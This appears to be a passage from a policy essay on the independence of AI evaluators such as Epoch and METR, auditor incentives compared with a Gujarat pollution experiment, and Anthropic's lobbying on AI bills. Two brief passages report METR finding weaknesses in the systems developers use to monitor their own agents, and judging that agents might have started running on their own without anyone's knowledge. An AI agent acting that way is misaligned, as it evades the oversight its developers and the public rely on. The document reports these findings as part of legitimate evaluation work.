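Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they start work, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. It has largely kept the promise of public disclosure. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not their value.

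Epoch kept taking money from AI companies. In 2026 it did two more projects for OpenAI, one of them a "data audit" of FrontierMath. That June it released a new version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI, which had a strong interest in the scores, was again paying for work on the test, but this time the funding was public.

Epoch also depends on OpenAI less than it did, and could now afford to turn OpenAI down. An outsider roughly estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to build. The higher figure would be nearly half of the $4.1 million that Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, gave it in April 2024, but less than a tenth of the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave it in October 2026.

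Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly. It discloses this, but a research group that reports on AI progress would do better to hold other investments. In April 2025, Besiroglu and two colleagues left to found Mechanize, a start-up that planned to sell AI developers simulated workplaces for training their models. Nothing suggests that this affected how Epoch treated OpenAI, but it shows why a list of funders is not enough to identify conflicts of interest, since it doesn't include a person's next employer or customers.

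### METR's rules on money and publication

METR now also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", including junior ones. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written on the EA Forum that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR refused money from executives and from anyone it worked with on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that it was usually stricter in practice.

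The change was timely, because thousands of Anthropic employees will soon have shares to give away. It may not keep out all of that money, since METR accepts grants from pooled funds, such as those of the adviser Longview Philanthropy, and an Anthropic employee who gives to one doesn't direct where the money goes. But METR has little need to take risks with donors. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

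It does take a significant amount of free model use from the companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed this as a conflicting incentive. A company could stop this payment in kind at any time.

METR has gradually won more control over what it publishes.

| Work | What the company controlled |
|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, before METR became independent in 2023 | Everything was confidential, and METR had no right to disclose its findings |
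| Some later evaluations | The company reviewed and approved the report |
| Risk assessment of four developers, February to March 2026 | No approval of the public report, but each company could remove non-public information about itself or leave without anyone knowing |
| Assessment of Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |

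The last of these, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

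That is a legitimate reason, and a safety-minded person might well agree with it. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Outside experts are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, and here they can't help because they can't see it. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

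### The accusation that METR is not independent

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei named METR as an example and compared the idea to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

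Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people in a company's finance department would normally have to withdraw from auditing it, and Gyges thought METR would not meet that standard.

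Others attacked METR that month for different reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some critics objected to evaluators' ties to effective altruism. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, claimed that METR belonged to a network of experts who were using fear of AI to gain power over what models may say. It also complained that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders. These charges have little bearing on whether METR goes easy on Anthropic, and the claim about power is nearly the opposite of Gyges's complaint that METR has none.

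In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relations with the companies and that this shaped the project. METR let companies drop out silently and challenged only the more serious removals of text. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, but says the project was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

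METR deserves credit for this candour, but the choices had a drawback. Customers, investors and legislators would very much like to know which of the four companies is the most careless. METR may have had a good idea of the answer, but the terms on which it got access gave it a reason not to say.

METR's published work is the stronger part of its defence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic report which concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

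METR also published its original review alongside an updated one that reflected Anthropic's planned changes, and recommended reading the original. Anthropic therefore could not remove the criticism by correcting the report. In two other projects, each lasting three weeks, METR staff looked for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new ones in both.

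A critic could reply that METR finds fault with the reasoning and then endorses the result. That describes the May review, but it fits the assessment of the four developers less well. METR concluded there that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on their own, on a small scale, without anyone's knowledge, a finding no company would choose to advertise.

Gyges was right about authority and mostly right about social ties, but wrong to suggest that METR's work provides no check. METR can embarrass a company but can't make it do anything, and how much METR can find out depends on how much the company cooperates.

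### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Factories in western India provide better evidence on how to get honest reports from auditors. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution each year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Over two years they made these changes:

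- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked in both systems were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

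Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But it is strong evidence against relying on auditors' professional pride, because most of these auditors gave the customer what it wanted even though they were licensed and had a legal duty to report accurately.

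### Who picks, pays and dismisses

None of the current arrangements for AI comes close to the Gujarat reform.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | Not the plant |
| Reviewers under Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors, when METR is the reviewer | Anthropic |
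| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 | The developer | METR's donors in its case; others may charge the developer | The developer, by ending their access |
| Auditors under the White House accord, due by 31 December 2026 | Each of the six companies | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |

Anthropic's February policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. If a fee doesn't count as a financial interest, a reviewer couldn't own shares in Anthropic but could earn its whole income from it. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) are better, because they also rule out evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally. METR might struggle to meet them on a strict reading, because it accepts so much free use of the companies' models.

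The October criteria accompanied the news that Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report on Claude would be bad for its own sales, because in December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

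That seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed. The letter says a developer may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator must have full editorial control. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, who should be free to explain where they disagree. It permits a fixed fee, as Apollo would want, and lets the company choose who gets it.

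Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critical essays about the Forum, does not think its members are independent. His evidence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is mostly about funders and staff. Many of the twelve member organisations share funders, and staff move between them and AI companies. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

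Bak-Coleman's second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the Forum's detailed standard for independence. He found that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under test and offers him a job at four times his salary halfway through the evaluation. The example is exaggerated, but a rule against it would be easy to write. Evaluators could be required to report any job talks with a developer, leave the project while the talks last, and wait a year before joining a company they had assessed. Access is a harder problem, because only the company or a law can guarantee that a critical evaluator will be allowed back next year.

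OpenAI's first agreements with evaluators show how loosely a company can interpret its own promise. In September, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the research company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as meeting the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible. Anthropic describes the accord as asking companies only to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

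### Could the Gujarat system work for AI?

Paying auditors from a central pool would be simple. The six companies could contribute according to their size. The pool could also pay evaluators like METR that won't take money directly from a developer, if those evaluators agreed.

Random assignment is harder for AI evaluators because there are so few of them and they specialize. In Gujarat any licensed auditor could measure smoke at any plant, but among the Forum's twelve members, an expert on biological weapons can't replace one who studies deception by AI agents. Random assignment would stop a company from picking the most lenient member, but it would not help if the whole group, which has the same donors and friends, shared a blind spot. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, which would help more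 with shared blind spots.

Back-checks would also catch less, because a second evaluator may easily miss a weakness that took the first one three weeks to find, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same number. Suppose an auditor can win a renewal worth $2 million by overlooking a fault, and independent experts repeat one audit in five. If the experts always found the fault, the auditor would have a 20% chance of getting caught, and the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh the renewal. If they found it only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. Random assignment would help, because an auditor that the company can't rehire has much less to gain by overlooking a fault.

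The biggest difference is that under the accord, no official has to act on what the auditors find. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because a regulator with real powers read the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions about developing AI. Apollo proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly whether those claims hold up. Publication is a weaker sanction than closing a plant, but customers and legislators could act on the published findings.

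A company that adopted these rules alone would risk looking worse than its rivals, because its auditor might be stricter than theirs. Six companies that have already signed the same agreement could avoid that problem by adopting the rules together, which would not require a new law. They could pay into one fund, let an outside body choose the auditors from a list, and agree that any auditor who loses access may tell the public why.

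## A developer that asks to be regulated

The six companies can withdraw from the White House accord at any time. A law could require them to admit auditors and act on the findings, and Anthropic has said for years that it wants laws for frontier developers. It may be accepting a burden to protect the public or seeking an advantage over its competitors. Its record on particular bills is a better guide to its motives than its general statements, because a bill's terms show whom it would burden and which other rules it would eliminate.

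### SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

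Anthropic would not support the bill as it stood. In July it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to let the state penalise a developer only after a disaster. Courts would then consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer was to blame. Wiener accepted much of this. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

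Anthropic's changes weakened the bill and reduced legal risk for all developers, including Anthropic. A company trying to burden its competitors with compliance work would have asked for a stricter bill. The changes would have left the public at greater risk, because a developer with a reckless plan would have faced no penalty until something went badly wrong.

The bill would have imposed no costs on start-ups until they could afford a $100 million training run. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, faced more risk, because they could have been liable for a modified copy unless whoever modified it had spent at least $10 million doing so. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill would harm open development. She had recently co-founded World Labs with money from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that was campaigning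 against the bill. Newsom, by contrast, gave the exemption that protected small companies as a reason for his veto, objecting that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. That July he expanded the bill to require transparency from the largest AI companies, drawing on advice from experts Newsom had convened, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and it places lighter duties on smaller ones. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

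Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law required little change from Anthropic, which already published most of what it mandates. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million threshold. Open-weight developers have the same duties as other developers of their size and don't have to control what people do with copies of their models.

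*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. Amodei later wrote, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". Even so, a company's support for a law that mostly requires what it already does is weak evidence that it is giving anything up. The law does stop a competitor from quietly dropping a precaution that Anthropic takes voluntarily. That helps both Anthropic and the public, much as a legal minimum does in Laufer and colleagues' model.

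### Twenty million dollars for candidates

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit led by two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. The group backs candidates of both parties who favour safeguards on AI. It wants developers to disclose more about their models, supports export controls on AI chips, and opposes any federal law that overrides state rules without offering stronger protection.

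Disclosure rules would again cost Anthropic little. Export controls would mainly hurt chip makers and Chinese developers, whose open-weight models compete with Claude at lower prices, so Anthropic gains from them whatever its motive. But Anthropic was also paying for a campaign that could leave it with many sets of state rules, and a company that sells nationwide would normally prefer one.

### The leaked bill

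On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates attacked it for days. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long seen as the company promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

The draft would have required independent evaluators to check developers' models. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department.

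To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

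Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's draft better on company security and on the risks of AI that does AI research. But Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The experiment in Gujarat suggests he was right, since auditors there did the same while the plants chose and paid them.

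An early version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, safety advocates were presenting the FRONTIER Act as the stronger option.

Both bills would displace much of the state law on catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting. California is still deciding how to apply its law, SB 53, and Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that its choices matter well beyond the state. Anthropic's draft went further than the FRONTIER Act by also barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It did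 not affect state laws on child safety and civil rights.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

### Anthropic's defence of the draft

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the wording on state law was not precise enough and that Anthropic would change it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators, for example. He also said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. Overriding some state law may therefore be necessary to pass any bill, but a company that opens with this concession is unlikely to get a better deal.

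Cimino said that the power to block a model needs safeguards against abuse, but added that the government would keep that power. Anthropic had good reason to worry after losing two models to export controls in June.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He wanted a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. An order that took effect at once and lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it would also address much of Cimino's worry.

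In December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft is poor evidence of a plan by Amodei. It is better evidence that a company's policy staff, in the ordinary course of their work, will write a bill that suits their employer without being told to.

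The table shows who would have borne each proposal's costs. Some entries are inferences from the proposals' terms, because nobody has published a full estimate for any of them.

| | Anthropic | Smaller rivals | Open-weight developers | Law displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Safety plans, yearly audits, lawsuits after a disaster | Nothing unless training costs passed $100 million | Possible liability for modified copies | No state law |
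| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Little beyond its existing practice | Lighter duties below $500 million in revenue | Same duties as others of their size | City and county rules on catastrophic AI risk made since 2025 |
| Public First Action's aims | The $20 million gift, and several sets of state rules | Depends on the laws that follow | Fewer advanced chips for Chinese developers | None without stronger federal protection |
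| Leaked draft, 2026 | Evaluators' fees, security rules, a small chance of a court order | The same fees would take a larger share of revenue, if the law covered them | A court order would have to come before release, since nobody can recall published weights | State rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents, and state power to suspend a model |

In both its response to SB 1047 and its leaked draft, Anthropic accepted duties to plan, test and disclose, but resisted giving officials discretion over what it does. In 2024 it asked that the bill create no new agency and impose no penalties before a disaster. Its 2026 draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards and required the department to go to court to block a model.

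Amodei can fairly reply that Anthropic has made real sacrifices. In October he listed some from the previous year, including strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. But Anthropic chose to make each of these sacrifices and can reverse most of them, and a law matters most when a company is unwilling to make them.

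Amodei's latest proposals would take away more of that choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast companies may improve their models and let AI take over AI research. Speed limits would cost the leading developers the most in lost sales of better models. They could also preserve those developers' lead if competitors had to obey the same limits, or shrink it if the limits applied only at the frontier. It is impossible to say which until Amodei's principles become a bill.

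### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

SB 53 is a poor example of what he described, since its main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to hurt them. Anthropic can also hardly be responsible for most of what state legislatures do on AI. The R Street Institute counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in a single year, and Anthropic has publicly backed only a few.

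The New York Times reported the following month that Sacks himself still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest and had obtained ethics waivers from the White House. His investments are a reason to check his argument carefully but not to assume it is false, which is the same standard applied here to Anthropic.

The R Street Institute's version, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, is more careful because it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. R Street adds that competitive pressure may lead AI companies to seek government protection through rules that burden their competitors. The lead in AI has moved among five or six developers, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

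Suppose an outside evaluation costs $5 million (an invented figure) whatever the size of the company. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. So if a law like SB 53 also required evaluations, medium-sized developers just above the threshold would have the most reason to complain, though arguments about small firms and giants rarely mention them.

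R Street shows that established developers have a motive to lobby for rules that would hurt their competitors, but it gives no example of one that did so for that reason. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer companies. The secret testing framework of 2026 fits the complaint about transparency, but it fits the idea that companies are scheming less well, since Anthropic was the first to lose access to its own market.

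### What researchers have found about capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

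| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' regard for high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Seventeen interviews cannot show how often capture happens. The interviewees were reporting their judgments, and they could have missed channels of influence that leave few traces. But the study corrects an assumption behind much of the argument about Anthropic, that a captured regulator produces too many rules. The leaked draft fits the experts' fears much better than it fits Sacks's. It would have replaced state laws with a federal system that was weaker in some respects, and circulating a draft bill is one of the most direct ways a company can set the agenda.

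Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them described in 100 news articles. Many involved influence over public debate, and many others involved companies evading laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour, or stretching their meaning. The most common narratives used to justify such conduct were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

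The 249 instances come from news reports, so they are weak evidence of how common each mechanism is. The study's definition of capture is also much broader than Kwak's. It includes breaking privacy law, which a company can do without influencing any regulator. The finding about narratives is more useful, and it doesn't depend on whether "capture" is the right word.

If legislators keep hearing that regulation stifles innovation, advocates will naturally answer that their rule won't, or that it will even help. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, and Newsom said when he signed it that California could protect people while its AI industry thrived. Such answers may be necessary to pass anything, but giving them means accepting the opponents' premise that a rule should be judged by its effect on innovation, which begins the process the framing claim describes.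 Advocates could instead say that the rule will cost companies money and explain why it is worth it. Supporters of SB 53 could have said this safely because the law cost so little.

### Is AI safety a corporate plot?

In October 2026, as AI companies called for slower development, some commentators suggested that the companies' warnings were a scheme to raise share prices, distract people from present harms or shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called all three stories clearly false. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the founders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very foolish.

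Alexander bases his account of expert opinion on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and that Yoshua Bengio turned to activism without having worked for a major developer. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company and isn't worried.

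People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, and "unaffiliated" experts may still have industry ties, since Abdalla and Abdalla found that many AI professors take money from large technology companies. But a grant from Google or Amazon seems unlikely to lead a professor to tell a survey that AI might end humanity. Alexander is right that the companies did not invent this fear, though his evidence doesn't show that the experts support any particular law.

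His evidence about the founders is mostly about Amodei, who took part in a long discussion of the risks from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was already discussing how to get competing developers to cooperate on safety. This makes it very unlikely that he made up his concern to sell Claude. Karpf (2026), who is much more hostile to the safety movement, also grants in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that industry insiders believe their warnings, but he doesn't think their sincerity is a reason for others to believe them.

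Someone can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still ask for different rules at different times. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that governments should regulate superhuman AI. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have believed in the danger throughout and changed his mind about the remedy for good reasons. But by 2025 OpenAI had far more to lose from a slow regulator, and a person in his position could easily find the arguments against licensing more convincing.

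Calling its own product dangerous can seem foolish for a company, since it invites the government to restrict the product. Anthropic described the hacking abilities of Mythos and soon had to withdraw the model, which is some evidence that the description was not marketing. Still, the warnings have plainly not ruined Anthropic's business, given its record share listing in November. A company can also benefit from a warning that it did not issue for commercial reasons. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that calling for regulation gets Anthropic accused of hype and regulatory capture.

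Alexander's reply is a good answer to the claim of a plot, but it hardly addresses R Street's version, which already assumes that the advocates are sincere. R Street is arguing about who gains from the rule, and a founder's opinions in 2013 don't help answer that. The leaked draft illustrates this, since people who sincerely fear catastrophe could have written it, and it could still have served Anthropic's interests at the public's expense.

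### The money against regulation

Anthropic's $20 million was a response to a larger sum raised by opponents of strict AI laws. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who oppose such laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its biggest backers include a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, which spend on state elections.

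These donors have at least as clear an interest as Anthropic does. A venture capital firm with many AI investments gains if its companies spend less on compliance, and Brockman owns a large stake in OpenAI. The safety side compares less well on disclosure. Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it must name its donors, though its sister non-profit doesn't have to. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors either, and Anthropic's gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

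The two sides are also closer on state law than their advertising suggests. Leading the Future wants a single national framework to replace differing state rules. Anthropic's leaked draft was closer to that position than to the position of Public First Action, which Anthropic funds.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, examined the campaign against safety advocates that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September. Writing for the newsletter Model Republic, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 X posts from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a cult of doom, linking AI safety to the "woke left", and targeting METR. All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation.

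Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the industry, the White House or political groups. He named Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, a16z and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts and which has ties to Innovation Council Action. He concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets.

That is a reasonable conclusion about who was posting, but the evidence for coordination is thinner. Hostile posts would probably rise suddenly after a resignation that millions of people read about, whether or not anyone organised them. Payment records or shared instructions would be better evidence than timing. Johnston searched for attacks on safety advocates but did not do the same count for posts by the advocates and their funders. He also runs a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, so he is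 a party to the dispute. He does report that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as company hype.

Brockman's spending is also hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of capture. If safety laws mainly protected the largest developers from competition, the president of one of them should be spending money to support such laws, but he is paying to stop them. R Street could answer that a law which suits Anthropic might not suit OpenAI. That is possible, but then defenders of the theory have to specify in advance which companies will gain from which rule.

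Brockman wanted Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who defended states' right to pass AI safety laws, to lose his primary in June 2026. But the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). Many of these donors presumably own OpenAI shares, so they were supporting rules that could cost them money. Anthropic employees and executives gave to the same side. Their gifts may be just as sincere, but their motives are harder to judge because the laws they support might also benefit Anthropic.

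## When promoting regulation as good for industry is an ethical conflict

Whether Anthropic's employees are sincere is a separate question from whether they would gain from the laws they support, so evidence about one does little to settle the other.

An advocate who promotes regulation as good for the AI industry can go wrong in three ways. They may be insincere, giving reasons they don't believe. They may have a conflict of interest, if they stand to gain from the growth they promote. Or they may drift, gradually coming to judge every rule by whether it helps the industry grow. The framing claim implies that legislators will drift in this way, but advocates and officials can too.

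Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that hospitals may buy only X-ray-reading software that an outside laboratory has tested. A campaigner at a patients' charity expects the rule to shrink the market but tells legislators it will create jobs. The campaigner is being insincere, despite gaining nothing from the market's growth and still judging rules by the injuries they prevent.

A radiologist who owns shares in a software maker has a conflict of interest when she advises the legislature on a rule requiring testing. The conflict exists even if she honestly believes that testing will raise sales and would support the rule if it lowered them.

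Suppose an official with no investments has promoted the rule for years by arguing, correctly, that hospitals buy more software once somebody has tested it. A colleague suggests telling patients when software has read their scans. The official shows drift by rejecting the idea because it might put hospitals off, without ever asking whether patients would be better off.

The remedies differ too. The campaigner should stop making the claim, and the radiologist should declare her shares and leave the decision to others. Neither remedy would help with the official, who has told the truth and has nothing to declare. Critics of AI governance sometimes take share ownership as a sign that someone is lying. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they cite someone's obvious sincerity as proof that money has not affected their judgment.

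### Borrowing an ally's reasons

Advocates often give reasons they don't share. For example, someone who cares only about patients may tell a senator that testing will help local software firms, because the senator cares about those firms. The philosopher John Rawls described an honest way to do this.

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, asked how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality can justify laws to one another. He thought officials and candidates should defend their positions on basic questions of justice with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept. He also described a different kind of argument, conjecture, in which a person argues from what they take to be someone else's beliefs to show that those beliefs support a shared political conclusion. For example, a secular person may suggest to a believer that toleration is a limit God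 sets on our liberty, without claiming to believe it.

Rawls insisted that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker has to explain what they are trying to do and say that they don't hold the premises they are arguing from.

Rawls's conditions for conjecture are useful in lobbying, even though he was writing about constitutions and basic justice rather than software tests, and did not apply his rules for public debate to campaign groups or the press. The conditions stop a borrowed argument from misleading anyone about the person who makes it.

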